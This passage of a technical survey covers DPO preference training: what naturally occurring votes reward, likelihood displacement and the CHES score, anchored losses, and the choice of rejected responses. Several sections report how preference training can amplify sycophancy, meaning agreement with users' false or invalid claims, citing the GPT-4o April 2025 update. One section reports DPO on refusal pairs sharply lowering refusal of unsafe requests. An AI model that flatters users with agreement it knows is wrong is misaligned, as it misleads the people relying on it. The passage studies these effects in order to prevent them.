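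The DPO loss may explain why a low starting probability matters. Suppose a pirate answer starts out $e^{150}$ times less likely than a plain one. This number is invented, but such ratios are possible because answers are many tokens long. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on the pair falls to 0.01 once training has raised the odds of the pirate answer relative to the plain one by a factor of $e^{46}$. The model has learned the preference almost perfectly as measured by the loss, but it is still $e^{104}$ times more likely to give the plain answer. With $\beta=0.01$, the same loss requires a factor of $e^{460}$. That would make the pirate answer more likely than the plain one, but the lower $\beta$ also lets the model move much further from the reference model, which risks broken output.

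The bold headings were different because Llama already wrote about six of them per answer, so training only had to strengthen an existing behavior. Training against false agreement falls somewhere between these cases, since most models correct some users without being asked. A model that almost never does may need the kind of prompting the Index developers used, and even then the pirate experiments suggest the corrections might not appear once the prompt is removed.

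## Naturally occurring pairs

Naturally occurring pairs come from comparisons that already exist, so the trainer did not control who wrote the responses, how they differ or why the voter chose one. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors ask whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. On Reddit, users reply to a post and other users upvote the replies. Neither site requires voters to give a reason.

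Some causes of a vote aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar voting site run by the French government. It notes that a faster answer may seem more reliable and that some visitors may not read both answers. A language model can learn such causes only through text properties that correlate with them. For example, if small models answered faster and wrote more plainly, votes for speed would look like votes for plain writing.

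### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure (features that differ between the two responses in a pair) from those its voters express (features that predict which response wins).

In the log-linear model, a feature is measurable if its second moment is above zero. Unlike the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses, the second moment doesn't depend on the labels, so a trainer can check which features are measurable from a set of responses before paying for any labels.

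Movva and colleagues find these features without starting from a list of guesses. They represent each response as a text embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of some property and negative if the second does.

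GPT-5 labels each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and describing what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting". A smaller model then uses the description to choose the response with more of that property in each of 300 other pairs. If its choices don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test on average. Only 13 passed when the researchers replaced the SAE with the 32 most variable embedding dimensions.

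Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the votes with a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins})=\sigma(b_0+b_jz_j+g\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer. They report the result as a change in win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

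### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Only the LMArena and Reddit votes are fully natural in the sense used here. Crowdworkers made the choices in HH-RLHF at Anthropic's request, and recruited annotators made those in PRISM and Community Alignment while discussing values with language models. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the Tülu 3 mixture consists of pairs used to train that model. The table shows some of the larger or more informative effects.

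| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
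| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Gives a short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

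Preferences about refusals and jokes differ between datasets. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one model declines a sexual or violent request and the other fulfils it, and voters almost always chose the model that fulfilled it. HH-RLHF annotators preferred the refusal. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so the conflicting labels may partly cancel out. A model might also learn to joke or refuse depending on which dataset a prompt resembles.

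Some of these preferences would teach a model the wrong behavior outside the situations that produced them. In Community Alignment, for example, annotators penalized sustainability. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Movva and colleagues think the annotators disliked the topic because it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid sustainability even when the user needs to hear about it. Similarly, the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF might teach a model never to admit doubt.

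### How sampling changes what votes can measure

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the measurable features differ between the two datasets. Responses in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Responses in Community Alignment have a fairly consistent style but differ in content, such as whether they suggest practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM sampled its responses independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model to write several responses representing diverse values. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to these sampling methods, although the datasets also have different annotators.

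Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, kept PRISM's prompts and changed only the responses to isolate their effect. The first set contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third contained groups of four responses that Llama wrote together when asked for diverse values. GPT-4o labelled each set by choosing the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular beliefs. The researchers then trained Llama models on the labelled pairs with DPO and other methods.

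Models trained on either independently sampled set beat the originals on the target value about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the third set won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the trained models, so its errors should not explain the difference between sets.

Coverage explains the result. On a separate set of everyday prompts, only 15% of groups of four independent samples included a response with traditional values. Asking for diverse responses raised this to 60%. Using 21 models didn't solve the problem, because models can differ in style and still express the same values.

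### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether they could use their features to change what a model learns. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on LMArena votes and measured it on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. On the safety questions it scored 8.9%, so it usually preferred an unsafe answer. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other questions did not clearly fall.

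This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and observed a change in the trained model. It shows that the refusal pairs had been pushing the reward model towards unsafe answers. But swapping the labels both removes that push and rewards refusals. Comparing it with deleting the pairs would show how much of the gain comes from each effect. As with Crome, a gain for a reward model may not carry over to DPO.

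### What a correlation with votes can predict

The regression can't show why people voted as they did. Voters may like Markdown, or they may like well-organised answers that happen to use it. Annotators' explanations provide some further evidence. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of explanations mentioned at least one of the four features most active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

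Movva and colleagues point out that a feature doesn't have to cause votes for a model to learn it. If accurate answers tend to have headings, a model may learn to add headings even when voters reward only accuracy.

However, the win rates in the table differ from the weights a model will learn, because each regression includes only one feature and length. A feature's estimate therefore also includes the effects of anything else that tends to accompany it. In the log-linear model, this makes the estimate more like a mean difference than a final weight.

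The features also miss some of what predicts votes. On average, they captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but this share was 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Embeddings probably encode little about whether an answer is correct. The SAE also takes only the responses as input, which is a serious limitation for a trainer concerned with false agreement, because "Yes, that's right" can be sycophantic after one prompt and correct after another.

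### Length and formatting in human votes

Length and formatting are easier to measure directly. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on Compar:IA across 116 models. They estimated the effects of length, formatting and language together, controlling for which model wrote each response. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are small. Raising even odds by 11% gives a win rate of about 52.6%.

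The effects of formatting, length and language are also hard to separate. On its own, bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning a vote. This fell to 19% when the researchers controlled for other formatting features, and to 11% when they also controlled for length and language. Longer answers may also be more complete, so some of the length effect may reflect quality. Training on these votes also doesn't correct for which model wrote each answer, so if better models use more bold text, the trained model can learn to treat bold text as a sign of a good answer.

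The bias toward longer responses depends on the voting procedure and the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares role-playing responses, the winner was longer only 51.05% of the time. The responses were short, and annotators had to apply detailed criteria and justify each choice, so we can't tell which of these conditions mattered most. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, preferred responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

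Reward models can turn a small imbalance in their training data into a larger bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several reward models. When only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. Yet on pairs edited to differ mainly in jargon, the rankings of reward models trained on the collection differed from the human majority's preference more than half the time. The imbalance was larger for lists and similar structure, at 65.5%, but the models' rankings mostly matched people's preferences.

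### Do voters prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much responses agreed with the user in three of the same datasets. They kept only interactions in which the user made a claim, and they used Gemini 3 Flash to rate each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the next table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns give this gap for valid factual claims and for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

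| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, because a response should agree with a valid claim. The LMArena results for invalid moral claims are more worrying, because people apparently rewarded validation more when it was less appropriate. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged these claims.

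Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the voting procedures contribute to these differences. LMArena visitors vote for whichever response they like, HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagine that they wrote the request, and Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voting procedure.

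A model can learn sycophancy even from appropriate votes. If most users in the data make valid claims, the votes do little to separate agreement with valid claims from agreement in general, so the model may learn to agree in general.

### From votes to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how optimisation magnifies such a preference. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with a false claim, and let $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_C$ be the average scores of its agreeing and correcting responses. For weak optimisation, and with $\beta$ defined as in the DPO loss, the change in $p$ is approximately

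$$\Delta p\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_A-\bar r_C).$$

Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher on average. A model that already corrects almost every false claim changes little, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

When $\beta$ is small, the change can be large. A 59% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36 in the Bradley-Terry model. If agreement were the only feature that affected the score, the ideal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of agreement by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 97% of the time. Real training rewards many other features and usually stops well short of the ideal policy, but the calculation shows how a weak preference in the votes can become a strong one in the model.

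OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic, fits this account. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the change. Users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the model. But the update combined several changes, and users rated single responses, so this case doesn't show what a model would learn from paired votes under DPO.

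Evidence from three openly documented models suggests that preference training is often not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

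These findings don't rule out an effect of human votes, because language models wrote or judged much of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the earlier training data came from other models that had been through preference training, so human preferences could have had an indirect influence. In all three model families, chosen responses also scored higher on average than rejected ones along a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy.

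Counting agreement in the pairs may not reveal the problem either. Blank and colleagues found that DPO passed sycophantic agreement to a model even though agreement of any kind was slightly less common in the chosen responses (5.93%) than in the rejected ones (6.41%). Their pairs did not come from human votes, but the result shows that a model can learn a feature that is not more common in the chosen responses. The log-linear model with agreement as a separate feature would not predict this.

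### The case for using natural pairs

Natural pairs do have advantages over constructed ones. Joshi and He found that people who edit responses tend to make the same kinds of change. Forum users write replies that no editor would have thought of. Votes can also reveal preferences that few trainers would think to test for, such as whether people like a response to mention sustainability when the user asked about clothes. Movva and colleagues showed three outside researchers 47 features that predicted votes, and the researchers rated 41 of them helpful for understanding what people prefer.

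Some of these preferences might help a trainer who wants less sycophancy. Reddit voters favour responses that are critical and emphasise negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators tend to reject them. Yang and colleagues also found that the Stanford Human Preferences data, which comes from Reddit, scored lower on their sycophancy direction than the three models' own fine-tuning and preference data. A model trained on Reddit votes might learn to challenge users more often, but it would probably also pick up some slang and jokes.

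Pooling votes also averages over people who disagree. Community Alignment annotators strongly prefer lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% have the opposite preference. Standard DPO trains one set of weights for everyone, so the model would learn to avoid paragraphs even for the people who prefer them.

For a narrow target such as false agreement, most natural pairs are also irrelevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and found that about 11,000 to 18,000 in each contained a user's claim. Many of these claims were valid. They recommend checking voting patterns separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the data before training. A trainer could give more weight to pairs in which the user is wrong and the chosen response says so, while keeping the pairs that reward agreement with true claims.

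## What avoiding a feature amounts to, and where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on how much more log-probability the chosen response gains than the rejected one, regardless of how the pairs were made. When the chosen responses correct false claims and the rejected ones agree with them, a model can lower its loss while becoming less likely to give the corrections, as long as the agreements lose even more log-probability. It can therefore learn to avoid agreeing with false claims without learning to correct them.

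### Three ways to lower the same loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of DPO. In the invented example below, the chosen and rejected replies to a false claim each start with a probability of 2%. In all three outcomes, the chosen reply ends up 16 times as likely as the rejected one, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

| Outcome | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | All other replies |
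|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 8% | 0.5% | 91.5% |
| Both up, chosen more | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| Both down, rejected more | 0.8% | 0.05% | 99.15% |

In the last row, probability has moved from both replies to others that nobody labelled. If these are corrections worded differently from the one in the pair, the trainer has lost nothing. But they could also be evasive answers, or agreement in wording that the pair didn't include.

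*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this outcome likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### A one-word example

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, or on training with many examples or long responses. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

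| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "No", "Maybe", variants of "sure" |

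To choose its next word, a language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that word's vector and the hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. When a pair consists of single words, DPO pushes the hidden state along $W_c-W_r$, the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The score of any third word $z$ therefore changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_c-W_r\rangle$.

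"No" and "Never" both express negation, so negation largely cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from the other's. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for how ordinary the word is as a short answer. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 3). Subtracting the rejected word, "Never", from the chosen word, "No", gives (0, 2), which has no negation component. A step of 0.25 along this direction raises the score of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.5.

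If the model began with 80% on "No", 15% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it now has about 65%, 33% and 1.5%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 43 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times. But the model is also now about twice as likely to answer "Yes".

This can happen even in the log-linear model, where a feature that doesn't differ within a pair keeps its old weight. In this example, the weight on negation didn't change, but answers with negation became rarer because "Yes" has more of the feature that gained weight. So a trainer can't assume that training will preserve a behaviour just because both responses in a pair share it.

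If the rejected word had been "Yes", the difference would have been (6, −2). "No" and "Never" would both have gained at the expense of "Yes", and it wouldn't matter much that "Never" gained slightly more. Similarly, in the experiments, training on "Yes" over "No" drastically reduced the probability of "Yes" in two of the models, but much of that probability went to other ways of writing "Yes".

### The CHES score

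In longer responses, the hidden states at every token position matter too. If the model passes through similar states as it writes the two responses, lowering the rejected one also tends to lower the chosen one. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c,y_r)=\Big\langle \sum_{k}h_{x,y_{c,<k}},\ \sum_{k'}h_{x,y_{r,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert \sum_{k}h_{x,y_{c,<k}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

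Here $h_{x,y_{c,<k}}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first term compares the sum of these states with the corresponding sum for the rejected response. The second subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. Two identical responses have a score of zero, and a pair with unrelated states has a strongly negative score. The score can be positive, usually when the rejected response is longer.

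The formula simplifies a theorem about how the chosen response's log-probability changes during training. In the theorem, each inner product between two hidden states has its own coefficient, between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive, and they set them all to 1. They also assumed that training can move every hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the score needed an experimental test.

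One experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by a language model. It ranked the preference pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained three models separately on each group. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups. In the others it fell, and it fell further the higher the group's score.

Edit distance didn't predict displacement. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. This makes sense if displacement depends on how the model represents the responses. Two refusals can share few words and still have nearly the same representation, while adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. However, the pairs were general chat answers, so the result doesn't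 rule out displacement in pairs that an editor has deliberately made almost identical.

### How training on refusals can reduce refusal

Razin and colleagues also trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

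Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, and no pair preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal.

The model generated both answers in each pair, so a difference in authorship can't explain the result. How the reward model scores refusals can't explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

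After training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, both models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again with more than that. Keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response's likelihood also prevented the drop. This raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

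A trainer trying to reduce false agreement could run into the same problem. If her model already corrects most users, many of its self-generated pairs will contain two corrections, and DPO will lower the probability of one of them. The refusal experiment suggests that keeping these pairs can do harm.

### The conflict with small edits

Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to small edit distances earlier in 2024, and proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the scaled log-ratios of the two responses, as before, it is

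$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r-\lambda\max(0,-r_c)\big).$$

The extra term is a penalty that reduces the margin when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, and is zero otherwise. The model can still lower the loss by making both responses less likely, but $r_r$ must then fall more than $1+\lambda$ times as far as $r_c$.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other measures of distance from the reference model that would keep DPO from driving the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes replacing the direct use of a DPO-style loss on pairs whose responses the model treats as similar with a method that tries small changes to the model. The method favours changes that make the chosen response more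 likely and the rejected one less likely.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found another use for close pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the model performed worse when the two responses' ratings were closer. They then applied DPO only to pairs whose ratings differed by at least half a point, and followed it with supervised training on the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs. The resulting model scored higher on three benchmarks than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

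Supervised training makes it harder to isolate one behaviour. There is no rejected response to cancel out shared properties, so the model learns to imitate every property of the chosen response, including any traces left by an editor. The study also measured closeness by rating, and two responses with nearly equal ratings can be worded very differently.

Small edits leave fewer surface correlates for the model to learn, and Huang and Goyal give higher scores to pairs with small differences in wording and likelihood. But Razin and colleagues recommend pairs whose responses are clearly distinct.

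The two are easier to reconcile if "similar" refers to wording in the first case and to the model's internal states in the second. A correction and an agreement can share most of their words and still differ in the one respect the trainer cares about. The pairs most at risk are those where both replies agree with the user and the chosen one is just less enthusiastic, much like "No" and "Never".

This explanation combines separate studies, though, and none of them measured CHES on minimal-edit pairs that turn agreement into correction. Such an edit may also change the model's representation of the reply less than a person would expect, especially when a long explanation follows the changed words and is nearly the same in both replies.

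### What anchoring changes

The anchored objectives of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues try to control the direction in which each likelihood moves. Let $\delta(r)=\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest at $r=0$, where it equals ¼, and shrinks as $r$ moves away from zero in either direction. An APO-zero update moves the parameters along

$$\beta\big[\delta(r_c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\delta(r_r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

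The first term of the APO-zero loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down. At first, both log-ratios are zero and both weights are ¼, so the first step has the same direction as DPO's. APO-zero therefore can't prevent displacement at the start of training.

It can correct displacement later, because the two weights change separately. If the chosen response's log-ratio has fallen to −0.5 and the rejected one's to −3, the weights are about 0.235 and 0.045. The update then puts about five times as much weight on raising the chosen response as on lowering the rejected one, whereas DPO would weight them equally. The correction is weak if the chosen response's log-ratio has also fallen far, because its weight shrinks too.

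The corresponding update for APO-down is

$$\beta\big[\big(\delta(r_c-r_r)-\delta(r_c)\big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\delta(r_c-r_r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

At the start, the chosen response's coefficient is zero, so the update only lowers the probability of the rejected response. As the gap between the responses widens, the coefficient becomes negative and the update lowers the probability of the chosen response too. This "both down" outcome is intentional, and it makes sense when the model's usual answers are better than either response in the pair, because the probability can then move to those answers.

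On held-out pairs, APO-zero gave the highest log-ratios for both responses and APO-down the lowest, as intended. But a higher log-ratio doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the chosen response. After training on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, Llama still assigned higher probability to its own unrevised answers, because the revisions had been so much less likely before training.

Anchoring also doesn't determine which feature the model learns. The likelihood curves for GPT-4 Turbo's revisions and for its unrevised answers looked very similar, although training on the revisions improved Llama's benchmark scores and training on the unrevised answers often lowered them.

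Giving the chosen response more weight than the rejected one may make it harder to isolate a feature. In the log-linear model, the gradient of a response's log-probability is $\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]$, its features minus the model's current average. DPO subtracts two such gradients with equal weights, so anything the responses share cancels. If the weights are $w_c$ and $w_r$ instead, the coefficient of a feature with the same value $s$ in both responses changes in proportion to $(w_c-w_r)(s-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the model's average for that feature. If both responses are more formal than the model's average, extra weight on the chosen one makes the model more formal.

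DPO-Positive and added supervised terms have the same side effect. It is small when $s$ is close to $\bar s$, which should be the case if the model wrote both responses or if an editor made only slight changes to one of the model's answers. Anchoring and small edits may therefore work well together. The edits limit what the model can pick up, and the anchor keeps the chosen response likely.

### Does a better chosen response matter more than a larger difference?

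Studies disagree about which response in a pair has more effect on what the model learns. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They collected five answers to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model's scores to select answers of different quality. They then trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 on various pairings of these answers.

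When the worst answer was always rejected, choosing the best answer instead of the second-worst raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. In another comparison, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

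Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the ideal result of DPO. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can be. For a single feature, the formula implies no such limit. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones correct the user, and the rest agree. The ratio is then 1.5 for correcting and 0.67 for agreeing, so training multiplies the odds of correcting by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, or about 3,300 when $\beta=0.1$. A model that initially corrected the user half the time would end up doing so almost always, far more often than the 60% in the chosen responses.

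They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the pairs. That can be true only if training on one response doesn't affect any other. Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments show that language models don't work this way, because "Yes" gained probability even though it wasn't in the pair.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that models learn from the difference between the responses in a pair. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs and removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, but using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5. Similarly, in their experiment with bold headings, training a model to prefer three headings to two greatly increased the number it wrote, but training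 it to imitate answers with three reduced the number from 5.9 to 4.4.

They explain this with a simplified classifier that learns from two teachers, both of which may be less accurate than it is. Each teacher is partly right and partly wrong. If the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, subtracting the rejected teacher from the chosen one leaves a direction that points partly towards the truth. The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, but with many dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the classifier's own mistakes and rarely make them worse.

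The difference in quality doesn't fully explain their results either. They trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 on 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's answer. Performance improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from a model much weaker than the student produced smaller gains than expected from the size of the gap.

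Only two datasets made the student worse. They paired preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid good answers. This displacement occurred under the opposite of APO-down's assumption, since both answers were probably better than anything the student would have written instead.

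The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found their large effects on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers. On grade-school mathematics, the same improvement in the chosen response raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or reasoning. Their AlpacaEval scores also varied far more than that average. Improving the chosen response probably matters most when the benchmark score depends on how an answer is written.

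### Where the rejected response comes from

Pan and colleagues find that the rejected responses contribute almost nothing when the chosen responses are fixed, the trainer keeps drawing new rejected responses from the model as it learns, and $\beta$ is small. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is exactly zero, and a small $\beta$ gives every pair about the same weight. The rejected side therefore cancels out, and DPO becomes roughly supervised training on the chosen responses. In their UltraFeedback test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for supervised training. The model would then learn the habits of whoever wrote the chosen responses along with everything else, so using its own answers as the rejected ones wouldn't isolate a feature.

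The source of a fixed set of rejected responses can matter. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs. They first trained each model to imitate working programs by GPT-4o, then used DPO to train it to prefer other GPT-4o programs to ones that failed at least one test. Only the rejected programs varied. The table shows the share of sampled programs that worked for the 14-billion-parameter model. Before DPO, that share was 60.2%.

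| Rejected programs | Working programs |
|---|---|
| None (more imitation of GPT-4o) | 60.9% |
| From the model itself, after imitation training | 58.2% |
| From the model itself, before imitation training | 59.6% |
| From a 3-billion-parameter model | 62.6% |
| The same programs, moved to other problems | 62.0% |
| The moved programs, with their tokens shuffled | 61.7% |
| Gibberish of matching length | 60.9% |

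At every model size, training worked better with rejected programs from smaller models than with the model's own. Much of the benefit remained when the rejected programs answered the wrong problem, and some remained when they were no longer valid programs. A good part of what the model learned was therefore not about specific mistakes. But gibberish gave no benefit here, even though training suppressed it more strongly than any real program, so suppressing arbitrary text isn't enough.

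Cai and colleagues argue that the model's own failed programs work poorly as rejected examples because they are similar to correct programs. To test this, they sampled eight failed programs per problem from each source and chose which one to reject by its likelihood under the reference model, while matching length and the share of tests passed. For programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rejecting less likely programs gave 63.1%, and rejecting more likely ones gave 61.9%.

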